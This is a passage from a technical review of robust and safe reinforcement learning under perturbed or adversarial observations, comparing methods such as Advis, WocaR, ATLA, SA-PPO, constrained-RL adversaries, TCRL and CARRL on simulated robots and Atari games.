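Advis had the best worst-case score on all three robots, but its clean scores on Hopper and Walker2d were about a quarter below the best. Surprisingly, ATLA and WocaR did worse than the SA penalty on HalfCheetah and Hopper, even though they are designed to look many steps ahead and the SA penalty considers one step at a time. ATLA was at a particular disadvantage in this test because it had neither memory nor the smoothness penalty, and it was trained for far fewer steps than in the VALT comparison.

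WocaR's ranking also varies between laboratories. On Walker2d, it had the highest worst-case score of all the PPO agents in the VALT comparison but the lowest of the six methods in this comparison. The Advis researchers report that the published code for these methods sometimes differs from the published description, and that WocaR's code leaves out the state weights. They excluded ACoE because it had not learned the task after 2 million steps, so the strong scores for ACoE so far come only from its own researchers.

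Advis also took less time to train than ATLA, WocaR and PA-ATLA. With batches of similar size, it took about 1.4 times as long as ordinary PPO, compared with about 2.1 times for both ATLA and WocaR and 3.9 times for PA-ATLA. WocaR used fewer simulator steps, but this did not make it faster than ATLA here.

Whether Advis or SA-PPO does better on Walker2d depends on how much weight a designer gives to the most extreme attacks. Advis does better when the average covers the worst 2 per cent of attackers or fewer, and SA-PPO does better when it covers more. These are averages over attackers, not episodes, so they do not show how often a robot was harmed.

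### Scores under random noise

An ordinary faulty sensor is more like random noise than like any of these attackers. Belaire and colleagues warn that an agent trained against a learned adversary may perform poorly under such noise. In their HalfCheetah test with ε = 0.15, random perturbations cut PA-ATLA's score from 6,289 to 3,414, while their own agent's score fell from 4,426 to 4,387. The VALT comparison did not show such a large drop for PA-ATLA. Its PA-ATLA agent, which also had a smoothness penalty, fell from 5,137 to 5,022 on the same robot under uniform noise of the same size.

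Ordinary PPO agents lost little to noise in that comparison, as in the earlier tests, but ordinary SAC agents lost much more on two robots. On HalfCheetah, noise cut SAC's score by 42 per cent, from 10,985 to 6,411. That was still higher than VALT-EPS, which scored 5,900 under the same noise, so robust training reduced the loss but did not produce a better score. On Ant, noise cut ordinary SAC's score from 6,583 to 996, but VALT-SOFT's only from 6,719 to 6,552. Training on false observations therefore prevented most of the damage from random sensor errors on Ant without lowering the score on clean observations. SAC with the plain smoothness penalty did almost as well, averaging 6,117, though its results varied far more between episodes.

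## Experiments that count safety violations separately from reward

Random sensor errors barely lower the return of many trained robots, but they can make them unsafe. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, by Liu, Guo and colleagues, includes a simulated drone that earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries. The drone incurs a safety cost at each step in which it crosses a boundary or breaks a speed limit. Its return was 346 with accurate observations and 347 with small random errors, but its cost rose from 0 to 20.5, about four times the permitted 5.

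### A limit on expected harm

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises return while keeping the expected safety cost within a limit κ. When an adversary ν may alter the observations, the objective is

$$\max_\pi V_r^{\pi\circ\nu} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi\circ\nu} \le \kappa \quad \text{for every permitted } \nu$$

Here $V_r$ is the expected return and $V_c$ the expected total cost when policy π acts on the observations that ν supplies. The limit applies to the average over episodes, so individual episodes may exceed it.

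Training algorithms usually enforce the limit κ by giving cost a weight λ and maximising $V_r - \lambda(V_c - \kappa)$. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it is within it. In the blocked-road example, the agent learned to ignore a bad sensor because the penalty for a crash was only 100 points. With a limit of 2 per cent, λ would rise until the agent obeyed the sensor again. If training enforces the limit, it therefore prevents one way that noise training could make an agent dangerous, at least for errors like those in training.

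### Tempting policies

Liu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the cost limit. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, because no policy within the limit can earn more than the best one. If the delivery car earns a point for each metre and incurs a cost for each second above a speed limit, speeding is tempting. It would not be tempting if the cost limit were so high that even the fastest policy met it.

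If a tempting policy exists, the best safe policy has an expected cost equal to the limit. Suppose the limit is 5, a safe policy has an expected cost of 2, and a tempting policy has an expected cost of 20. The car could follow the tempting policy on one trip in six, chosen at random, and the safe policy on the rest. Its expected cost would then be exactly 5 and its average return would be higher, so the original policy was not the best safe one. The proof requires a policy that can make this random choice at the start of an episode, although Liu and colleagues argue that this isn't necessary in most environments.

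A policy at the cost limit violates the constraint if false observations raise its expected cost at all. In practice, training stops somewhat short of the limit. The standard agents in the experiments had average costs between 0 and 4.6 with accurate observations, but the remaining margin was too small to prevent violations when observations were false.

Liu and colleagues also calculate how much expected cost a single false observation can add in state s:

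$$\tilde{V}_c(s) - V_c(s) \le 2L\epsilon\, C_m\left(p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

L measures how quickly the agent's action probabilities change with the observation, $C_m$ is the largest cost of one step, and $p_s$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The formula suggests that an agent can protect itself by acting smoothly. It also suggests keeping a distance from hazards, but distance hardly affects the bound at the experiments' discount factor of 0.995, because the fraction equals 199 and $p_s$ is at most 1. For L = 1, ε = 0.05 and $C_m$ = 1, one false observation could add up to 20 to the cost. The corresponding bound for a whole episode exceeds 160,000, although the discounted cost can't exceed 200.

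### Adversaries that raise cost or reward

Liu and colleagues designed two adversaries for attacking and training constrained agents. The cost-raising adversary searches the permitted observations for the one that leads to the highest expected safety cost, while the reward-raising adversary searches them for the one that leads to the highest expected return.

If an agent already follows the best safe policy, it can earn more reward only by behaving like a tempting policy, and every tempting policy breaks the safety limit. For example, if a false reading understates the delivery car's speed, the car speeds up and delivers its parcels early. An operator who monitors only delivery times would not notice the violation.

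The table lists return, then safety cost, for standard constrained agents trained only on accurate observations. In all three tasks, robots earn reward for moving fast between two boundaries.

| Observations | Car-Run | Drone-Run | Ant-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 561, 0.2 | 346, 0.0 | 703, 1.3 |
| Altered to lower reward | 497, 0.0 | 265, 0.0 | 498, 0.0 |
| Altered to raise cost | 625, 184.0 | 340, 79.0 | 693, 65.6 |
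| Altered to raise reward | 625, 184.1 | 359, 78.8 | 714, 120.7 |

The reward-lowering attack left these robots at least as safe as before, probably because a robot that makes less progress is less likely to speed or reach a boundary. An agent trained only against such an attack would learn to keep its return high, rather than to stay within the safety limit. ATLA, for example, trains agents against an adversary whose reward is the negative of the agent's. This suggests that such methods would leave a constrained agent unsafe, but Liu and colleagues did not test this by training agents against a reward-lowering adversary.

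The conclusion also depends on the reward function. If a collision ends the trip and stops further reward, an adversary that aims to lower reward has an incentive to cause collisions, and one that aims to raise it may steer the agent away from them. Lowering reward and causing dangerous behaviour differ most clearly as aims when the dangerous behaviour is rewarded, as speeding is here.

### Return and cost after five kinds of training

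The experiments used a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant", each in two tasks. In the Run tasks, the robot must move fast without crossing the boundaries or breaking the speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted region, so it can earn more by leaving the region. The perturbation limit ε was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and ant, and the cost limit was 5 for all three. The costs are a proxy for danger and don't measure injuries or damage.

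Liu and colleagues trained all their agents with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty on safety violations. Besides standard agents, they trained agents on random noise, with the SA smoothness penalty, and against each of their adversaries. They increased the adversaries' ε gradually so that the agents would not become too conservative early in training. They trained five agents of each type and tested each for 50 episodes per condition.

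With accurate observations, all of these agents had average costs below 5. Their returns were:

| Task | Standard | Noise | SA penalty | Cost-raising adversary | Reward-raising adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 557 | 534 | 506 | 498 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 343 | 339 | 263 | 226 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 698 | 700 | 615 | 596 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 430 | 436 | 270 | 275 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 729 | 600 | 310 | 358 |
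| Ant-Circle | 187 | 140 | 198 | 122 | 123 |

Each cell in the next table gives two safety costs. The first is the average under random noise. The second is the highest average under any of five alterations: random noise, the two new attacks, the MAD attack (which changes the agent's action as much as possible), and a version of MAD that acts only when the estimated risk is high.

| Task | Standard | Noise | SA penalty | Cost-raising adversary | Reward-raising adversary |
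|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 16.7 / 184.1 | 1.0 / 183.9 | 0.0 / 13.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 20.5 / 79.0 | 1.2 / 33.3 | 11.1 / 56.9 | 0.0 / 13.5 | 0.0 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 2.2 / 120.7 | 2.0 / 81.0 | 1.1 / 122.7 | 0.0 / 5.3 | 0.0 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 29.6 / 89.2 | 2.1 / 103.5 | 5.1 / 126.3 | 0.0 / 9.0 | 0.0 / 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 14.3 / 42.0 | 7.3 / 32.8 | 3.2 / 72.8 | 0.0 / 11.2 | 0.0 / 12.3 |
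| Ant-Circle | 4.9 / 80.6 | 3.7 / 54.5 | 2.8 / 82.2 | 1.4 / 9.0 | 0.5 / 5.7 |

When the observation errors were random, every kind of training lowered the safety cost in every task. Noise training lowered it with little loss of return except in Ant-Circle. This is direct evidence against the idea that training on noisy observations generally makes agents more dangerous. It covers only one sort of degraded sensing, though, because the test noise had the same size limit as the training noise and the researchers did not test frozen or biased readings.

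Training against either adversary protected agents far better from attacks, but it lowered the return on accurate observations by between 10 and 56 per cent. The standard agents already met the cost limit on accurate observations, so the training improved safety only when observations were false. Such large losses in return may be avoidable. With FOCOPS, another constrained learning algorithm, training against the reward-raising adversary cut the Car-Circle cost under that attack from 48.9 to 0.8, while the return on accurate observations stayed at about 305.

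Some agents committed few safety violations but earned almost no reward. When Liu and colleagues combined the smoothness penalty with the reward-raising adversary, the Ant-Circle agent committed no safety violations but had a return of only 0.6. The penalty makes the agent respond to a falsely high-reward observation as it would to the true, less rewarding one, which can stop it from learning how to earn more. The researchers' safety rankings excluded agents whose returns were below 30 per cent of the standard agent's.

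### A guarantee that depends on the strongest adversary

The strongest cost-raising adversary is by definition the one that raises an agent's expected cost the most, so an agent that stays within the cost limit against it also stays within the limit against every other permitted alteration of its observations. Liu and colleagues prove that such an adversary exists and that choosing alterations at random would not raise the expected cost further, so the guarantee also covers random noise within the same ε.

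The guarantee requires that the rest of the task stays as it was in training, that no error is larger than ε, and that the agent has faced the strongest adversary. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because in practice the adversary relies on an imperfect estimate of future cost and an approximate search. The guarantee also covers only average cost, so it can't rule out a bad episode.

The experiments did not meet that condition. Agents trained against the cost-raising adversary kept their average cost below 5 in all six tasks when the same type of adversary attacked them. Under the reward-raising attack, their average cost exceeded 5 in every task except Car-Run. The cost-raising adversary was therefore not the strongest one, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents.

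Training against the reward-raising adversary gives a weaker guarantee. If the agent meets the cost limit under the strongest such attack, no permitted alteration can raise its return above that of the best safe policy, but the agent could still break the limit with a lower return. In practice, these agents had a lower average cost across the five alterations than the agents trained against the cost-raising adversary in every task except Car-Run, where both were close to zero.

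### Cases in which training raised the cost

Noise training made the Car-Circle agent safer under noise but less safe under all four deliberate attacks. Under each attack, it also earned a higher return than the standard agent. Under MAD, the standard agent's return was 181 and its cost was 4.9, while the noise-trained agent's were 337 and 103.5. The standard agent had probably strayed too far from its task to reach the boundary often, whereas the noise-trained agent kept earning reward outside the permitted region.

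The smoothness penalty had a similar effect in Drone-Circle. Under the cost-raising attack, it increased the return from 153 to 339, a clear success by the usual standard of return under attack, but it also increased the cost from 24 to 73. Both return and cost varied widely between episodes.

These cases show that training can preserve an agent's ability to do a task without keeping it within the safety limit. They don't show that the trained agents were more likely to take a hazardous action given the same reading, because each attack tailored its false observations to the agent it targeted.

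Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, also found that controllers that were safe on accurate observations could violate safety on altered ones without losing return. In their Drone-Run test, the noise-trained controller had a safety cost of 259, compared with 66 for the standard one. However, they tested only one copy of each controller and used larger perturbations than those used in training.

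### Observation errors that build up

A drifting sensor produces errors that are related from one moment to the next. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, studied a deliberate version of this problem, in which the false observation can change only gradually at first but the permitted change grows with time. Their method estimates the worst future safety cost without training an adversary:

$$\overline{Q}_c(s,a) = E\big[c + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Omega(s')} \overline{Q}_c(s',a')\big]$$

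This applies WocaR's worst-case calculation to harm, replacing the reward with the step's cost c and the minimum with a maximum. Ω(s′) is again the set of actions that a permitted false observation could trigger. (The paper's printed training loss has a minimum where this definition requires a maximum.) The method then keeps this worst-case cost below the limit. Two further constraints on the sequence of rewards are meant to make the agent harder for an attacker to predict.

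Xu and colleagues tested it on Run and Circle tasks with a simulated ball and car, using ten random seeds. In the table, the first figure is the cost under random noise and the second is under the gradually changing attack.

| Task | Standard | Noise | Cost-raising adversary | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 7.2 / 75.4 | 1.2 / 72.8 | 0.4 / 25.3 | 0.0 / 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 5.2 / 241.5 | 0.2 / 140.4 | 0.0 / 29.3 | 0.0 / 1.6 |
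| Car-Circle | 0.2 / 2.7 | 0.4 / 38.4 | 3.3 / 2.8 | 0.0 / 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 54.5 / 30.8 | 0.0 / 34.5 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.2 |

Noise training again reduced the cost under noise in most tasks. In Car-Circle, both costs were close to zero and the spread was much larger than the difference between them. Under the gradual attack, noise training reduced the cost considerably in Ball-Run but raised it from 2.7 to 38.4 in Car-Circle. Under the cost-raising attack, it raised the cost from 10.6 to 141.4 in Ball-Run and from 25.6 to 40.7 in Car-Circle.

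Liu and colleagues found an increase from 38.6 to 70.9 in Car-Circle under the same type of attack. It is suggestive that two studies found an increase, but both used the same family of tasks and the same base algorithm, and both had widely varying results.

The groups got conflicting results for adversarial training in Car-Circle. Xu and colleagues found that training against the cost-raising adversary increased the cost on accurate observations from 0.2 to 3.7 and lowered the return. Liu and colleagues found that it reduced the cost from 1.3 to zero. Neither difference is large compared with the variation between episodes, so it would be premature to conclude that the training made the car more dangerous.

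TCRL had the lowest cost under the gradual attack in every task. When Xu and colleagues removed the limit on worst-case cost, the cost rose from 3.8 to 17.5 in Ball-Circle and from 1.6 to 27.6 in Ball-Run, which suggests that the limit accounts for much of TCRL's safety. The attack was supposed to lower the agent's return, but in all four tasks TCRL's return was higher under attack than with accurate observations. The researchers attribute this to the agent's caution when it is not under attack. The attacker may instead have been weak against this agent, in which case TCRL's low costs overstate its safety. The researchers' headline percentage reductions are also misleading, because they divide by TCRL's own very small costs. In Car-Run, they give a fall from 34.5 to 0.2 as a reduction of more than 19,000 per cent.

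### Comparisons outside robots and vehicles

A limited search of work published since 2025 found no study outside simulated robots and vehicles that directly compared hazardous actions with and without training on perturbed observations. The search did not cover power grids or medicine, so such studies may exist there. Much of the related research addresses a different problem. The robust safe methods that *RobustRLlib* describes must respect a cost limit when the dynamics are uncertain, not when the observations are false. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) considers an adversary that can try to cause safety violations instead of reducing reward, but it does so by disturbing the environment itself.

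*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that an approximate policy for an agent with incomplete observations earned a reward of 3.43 at a safety cost of 0.684. The exact policy for an agent that sees everything earned 4.16 at a cost of 0.692, which was the limit. When the safety limit stays fixed, worse sensing can therefore lower reward rather than increase harm. Constrained learners also had fewer violations than unconstrained ones, but the study did not compare training on clean and altered observations.

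*Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (2026) counts deaths among simulated animals that search for food among predators. It compares decision rules, not training methods. Animals that trusted their perception gathered plenty of food when noise was low, but the number killed by predators rose rapidly as noise increased. Above a noise level of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, survival depended mainly on avoiding fatal mistakes. Animals that stopped to check their observations starved more often at high noise, while those that were sceptical but did not stop to check took fewer dangerous actions without all the drawbacks of checking. A safety measure that counted only attacks by predators would have left out the deaths from starvation that caution caused.

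## What inspection of trained policies shows

An agent might keep its safety costs within the limit because it stays away from a boundary or because it moves slowly everywhere, and researchers can't tell which from the costs alone. They can learn more by examining a trained agent's action values, overriding its choices, or testing which changes to an image alter its action. Most of the studies described here are by one researcher, Ezgi Korkmaz, who compared ordinary and adversarially trained agents in Atari games.

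### Forcing agents to take lower-ranked actions

Because a DQN agent takes only its highest-valued action, its score reveals little about the accuracy of the other values. Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, tested them by forcing agents to take their second-ranked action at some of the steps in a game. If an agent ranks its actions correctly, its second choice should be the least costly mistake available, and its score should fall only slightly. Korkmaz measured the fall as

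$$P = \frac{S_{clean} - S_{forced}}{S_{clean} - S_{min}}$$

where $S_{clean}$ is the agent's normal score, $S_{forced}$ is its score with the forced actions, and $S_{min}$ is the lowest score the game allows. A P of 0 means that the agent lost nothing, and a P of 1 means that it did as badly as possible.

The ordinary agents used double DQN (DDQN), a version of DQN designed to reduce its overestimation of action values. The adversarially trained agents used the same algorithm with the SA penalty. Forcing the second choice did less damage to the ordinary agents than to the adversarially trained ones, on average over ten episodes. In BankHeist, P never rose above 0.55 for the ordinary agent, even when Korkmaz overrode its choice in a large share of the states. Korkmaz concluded that ordinary agents estimate the values of non-optimal actions more accurately.

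Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper at the ICLR conference, extended the test to each agent's lowest-ranked action and to two more training methods. One is RADIAL. The other is Optimal Robust Policy (ORP), which Li and colleagues proposed in 2024 and which reduces the network's largest prediction error instead of its average error. Korkmaz plotted P against the share of states with a forced action and calculated the area under each curve, so that 0 means forcing the action never cost anything:

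| Game | Second-ranked action, ordinary | Second-ranked action, adversarially trained | Lowest-ranked action, ordinary | Lowest-ranked action, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191 | 0.449 | 0.398 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 | 0.414 | 0.393 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.311 | 0.241 |

Korkmaz does not name the adversarial training method used for these figures. The curves for ORP show the same pattern, and the *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* reports it for RADIAL in BankHeist and RoadRunner.

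In all three games, the adversarially trained agents lost more by taking their second choice than by taking the action they ranked last, so their ranking of rejected actions was wrong. The ordinary agents had the order right, although in Freeway the difference of 0.009 is no larger than the standard error. Korkmaz calls the adversarially trained agents' values "misaligned", meaning that their order doesn't match the consequences of the actions, not that the agents have harmful goals.

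The training seems to systematically distort how these agents rank the actions they reject. Korkmaz describes the agents' values for these actions as random, but a random ranking should make the two losses about equal, and the measured losses differ by 0.07 to 0.14 in the same direction in every game.

One possible explanation, which Korkmaz does not test, is that many Atari games include several actions with almost the same effect, such as moving left with or without firing. An ordinary agent's second choice may often be a near-copy of its first, so forcing the agent to take it reduces performance only slightly. The SA penalty pushes the best action's value above all others, including its near-copies, and may leave a harmless near-copy ranked below actions that do real damage. That would explain why, compared with ordinary agents, these agents lose more performance when forced to take their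 second choice and less when forced to take their last.

The test also measures accuracy only loosely, because an action value assumes that the agent takes the action once and then returns to its preferred policy, whereas Korkmaz forced actions repeatedly within one episode. The 2026 paper repeats the BankHeist figure of 0.55 from 2021, so the two papers are not independent evidence. A brief search, which did not cover the public reviews of the ICLR paper, found no replication by another group and no reply from the developers of the three training methods.

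### Why robust training can distort action values

Korkmaz also proves that accurate values can conflict with robustness. The proof uses two states a distance of 1 apart and a simple network whose action values change in a straight line between them. With ε = 0.05, the true values are:

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0.8 | 1 |

If the network learns these values exactly, its best action switches from A to B 0.024 of the way from state 1 to state 2. That is within the permitted perturbation, so a false observation can change the agent's action. Korkmaz's robust alternative raises the values in state 1 to 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. The agent still prefers A in state 1, and the switch now happens a third of the way to state 2, but the agent's estimate of A's value is 160 times the true value.

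The example shows that exact values can't be robust here, but it doesn't show that robust training must overestimate values. Keeping A at 0.005 and lowering B to −0.1 also moves the switch to about a third of the way along. The agent then values its chosen action correctly and undervalues the one it rejects.

Korkmaz's second proof concerns the order of the rejected actions. Suppose three actions have true values of 1, 0.5 and 0.45. The network can lower its total training loss by overestimating the best action and reversing the order of the other two, for instance with values of 1.1, 0.45 and 0.495. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this reduces the penalty by about 0.18 and adds less than 0.01 to the ordinary prediction error. The penalty depends on the highest-valued action other than the best one, so lowering the value of the second-best action reduces it most.

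This proof leaves out the constant c, the lead at which Zhang and colleagues' SA penalty stops falling. In the three-action example, the best action leads by 0.36 when the values are correct. If c is smaller than that, distorting the values would not lower the penalty. The proof therefore can't fully explain the errors that Korkmaz measured in SA agents, though similar distortions could arise in states where the actions are closer in value.

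ORP's errors need a different explanation, because ORP is supposed to keep even the largest prediction error small. Its formula in the *Supplementary Material* weights each error according to how often the agent visits that state and takes that action. Errors about actions the agent rarely takes may therefore have little influence on its training.

### When inaccurate values could become dangerous

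Overestimation is a known problem in ordinary Q-learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) traces it to the algorithm's use of the highest of several estimated values, which tends to select estimates that are too high. If two actions are each worth 10, and each is independently estimated at 8 or 12 with equal probability, the higher estimate averages 11.

In 2021, Korkmaz suggested that adversarial training might add to this problem, because it emphasizes keeping the same action ranked first more than estimating its value correctly. In the 2026 experiments, adversarially trained agents gave their best actions higher values than ordinary agents did, although both earned similar scores. Korkmaz takes this as proof of overestimation. The evidence is indirect, because agents with equal scores can earn their points at different times and so have different discounted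 returns. Comparing each predicted value with the discounted return that followed would be a more direct test.

If an agent overestimates every action by the same amount, its decisions don't change. Errors that differ between actions matter more, especially when the agent has to weigh several possible states. Suppose that the delivery car believes there is a 70 per cent chance that the gap is 11 metres and a 30 per cent chance that it is 9. It averages the action values over both. At 9 metres, holding speed is a rejected action with a true value of −150. The calculation changes if training has distorted that value to 20:

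| | Value of holding speed | Value of braking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × (−150) = −6.5 | 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 38 = 39.4 |
| Distorted value for holding at 9 metres | 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 20 = 44.5 | 39.4 |

When the gap is known to be 9 metres, the car brakes in both cases, because 20 is still less than 38. The distorted value makes it hold its speed only when the gap is uncertain. A test with accurate observations would therefore miss the error unless the experimenters forced the agent to take actions it would otherwise reject, as Korkmaz did.

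This example is hypothetical. The Atari agents did not average over possible states, and Korkmaz gave them accurate images in the forced-action tests. The results reveal a weakness that could lead to hazardous actions in a system that relies on the values of rejected actions, but they do not show that adversarially trained agents choose hazardous actions more often.

RADIAL's main advantage for safety is that it gives more weight to mistakes that lose more value, but inaccurate values could also undermine this. If the network's value for the rejected action is wrong, so is the weight. In the delivery car example, the distorted value would reduce the weight on holding speed at 9 metres from 188 to 18.

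### Brightness, blur and small camera movements

A camera with a dirty lens or a loose mounting alters the whole image at once. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, imitated such faults by changing the brightness and contrast, blurring the image, adding compression artefacts, or rotating, shifting or tilting it slightly. None of these changes used information about the agent's network. The table gives the loss of score on the same scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ten runs:

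| Change | BankHeist: SA penalty | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: ordinary | Pong: SA penalty | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.984 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.0 |
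| Rotation | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.989 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These results don't support the paper's claim that ordinary agents are more robust. Nearly every change ruined all three agents' performance, and the largest difference favours the SA penalty, which protected the BankHeist agent from blur almost completely. Korkmaz used the same strengths that had already disabled the ordinary agents, so those agents had little chance to outperform the others. Some of the changes were tiny, such as rotating the BankHeist image by 1.4 degrees or shifting it by one pixel in each direction.

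The claim is based on a further test, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes. Over a wide range of strengths, the ordinary agents lost less of their score than the adversarially trained ones. In the clearest example, increasing brightness by between 3.1 and 20, apparently on the usual scale from 0 to 255, had almost no effect on the ordinary agent but caused the adversarially trained one to lose nearly its whole score. Korkmaz doesn't say in the discussion which game this example comes from.

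An increase of 3.1 is about three times the largest change per pixel that Zhang and colleagues allowed in their Atari training, and 20 is twenty times that limit. The collapse therefore doesn't contradict any robustness guarantee, but it does mean that an agent trained against tiny alterations can do worse than an ordinary one when the light changes, at least in some games.

Random noise was much less harmful. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a workshop paper that summarises these studies, Korkmaz reports that Gaussian noise caused agents trained with the SA penalty losses of 0.02 in both RoadRunner and Pong and 0.06 in BankHeist. Perturbations calculated from an ordinary agent and shown to the SA agent caused losses of 0.40, 1.0 and 0.76 respectively. An attacker could therefore defeat the SA agent without access to its network, though these figures don't include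 an ordinary agent for comparison.

### Which image patterns and pixels change the action

Korkmaz explains the sensitivity to brightness in terms of spatial frequency. Low-frequency changes, such as haze or a shadow, vary gradually across an image, while high-frequency changes, such as speckle, vary from one pixel to the next. If adversarial training protects an agent mainly against speckle, it could leave the agent more exposed to haze.

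*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) looked for this shift in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. It applied the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest alteration that changes the agent's action, to both ordinary and SA agents, and measured how much of each alteration lay at each frequency. In all three games, the alterations that worked against the SA agents contained more low-frequency patterns than those that worked against the ordinary agents. This fits the brightness result, but the frequency test covered only alterations smaller than 1/255. Whether the shift also explains how agents react to real fog or glare remains to be tested.

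These attacks succeeded within the size limit that the SA agents were trained to withstand. A valid certificate rules out any change of action in the state it covers, so the attacks must have succeeded in states without a certificate, or on agents with fewer certificates than those that Zhang and colleagues tested.

Korkmaz also set each pixel to zero in turn to see whether the agent's preferred action changed. If it did, Korkmaz recorded how much worse the new action was, according to the agent's own action values for the unaltered image. This produces a map of the pixels that the agent's decisions depend on. Korkmaz measured how concentrated each map is with a ratio,

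$$S(K) = \frac{\|K\|_1}{\|K\|_2}$$

where K is the map, the numerator is the sum of its entries (ignoring their signs), and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. If n pixels matter equally and the others not at all, the ratio is √n, so squaring it gives an equivalent number of important pixels:

| Game | Ordinary agent | SA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
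| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

The SA agents' decisions depend on far fewer pixels. A pixel counts only if setting it to zero changes the action, and the SA penalty is designed to make such changes rare, so the low count isn't necessarily a sign that dirt on a few critical pixels could mislead the agent. The ratio also leaves out the overall size of the effect. In addition, the maps rely on the agent's values for rejected actions, which Korkmaz's other work found to be inaccurate in adversarially trained agents.

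The location of the sensitive pixels may be more informative. In Freeway, the ordinary agent was sensitive to the part of the image where it moves, while the SA agent's sensitive pixels formed a regular grid. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training separates the agent's vulnerabilities from the features that matter to the task. The other games fit this explanation less well. In BankHeist, the two agents' sensitivity maps were similar, and the ordinary agent was sensitive to the fuel gauge, which matters because running out of fuel costs a life. In RoadRunner, the ordinary agent was sensitive to an area it can't reach.

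### More extreme actions after adversarial training

*Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) provides direct evidence that adversarial training can make actions more extreme. Simulated robots had to reach a goal while a learned adversary tried to steer them to a different one by altering their actions, not their observations. Each robot controlled its forward movement and turning with commands between −1 and 1, and Lee and colleagues counted how often it gave a command of exactly −1 or 1.

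Among 20 ordinary agents trained on a simulated car task, those that used extreme commands most often were the hardest to divert. This is probably because the adversary adds its own signal to the command and needs a large signal to reverse a command already at the limit.

Lee and colleagues then tried three ways of training agents against the adversary. Training both agent and adversary from scratch failed, as did training a new agent against an already trained adversary. Further training an agent that already knew the task worked for three of the five random seeds. Those three agents gave extreme commands much more often afterwards and withstood new adversaries, while the other two remained vulnerable. Lee and colleagues call these observations anecdotal, and they had selected all five agents for being easy to divert.

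In tests with the goals at least 0.5 units apart, the training reduced the number of times the adversary brought the robot to the wrong goal from 10.8 to 6.0 per episode, averaged over the five agents. The number of correct goals reached rose from 1.0 to 5.7 under attack but fell from 11.5 to 9.4 without an attack.

This result doesn't apply to faulty sensors, because a robot that receives a false observation may apply a strong correction in the wrong direction. Lee and colleagues contrast their finding with earlier work in which policies that respond smoothly to observations were more robust to attacks on those observations.

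Their study also measured goals reached and did not report collisions, so it can't show whether the extreme commands were dangerous. An extreme command can be the safest choice, as in emergency braking. To identify hazardous actions, the researchers would have had to record what was in the robot's path at each extreme command.

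## Simulated driving, flight and robot navigation

In a traffic or flight simulator, experimenters know what is in the vehicle's path, so they can use collisions as a clear physical measure of hazardous actions. Speeds and completed trips help show whether an agent with few collisions makes better decisions or is merely more cautious.

### Adding caution after training

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) presents CARRL, a method for protecting an agent that has already been trained on accurate observations. CARRL is the strict maximin method from the comparisons of counterfactual error. It leaves the neural network as it is and changes only the rule for choosing an action. This makes it a useful contrast to adversarial training, because its caution comes from the designer rather than from training.

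The agent prepares for the worst case over states. At each step, the program does three things:

1. It works out the range of true states compatible with the observation. The designer sets a robustness limit ε for each measurement, which can be zero for measurements that are always exact.
2. For each action, it calculates a lower bound, a number that the network's action value can't fall below anywhere in that range.
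3. It takes the action with the highest lower bound.

With a limit of 2 metres, the delivery car would brake on a reading of 11.

Finding the exact minimum takes too long for a moving robot, so Everett and colleagues approximate it. Most units in the network output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the input z to a unit could have either sign, lying between a negative number l and a positive number u, the method encloses the output between two straight lines:

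$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

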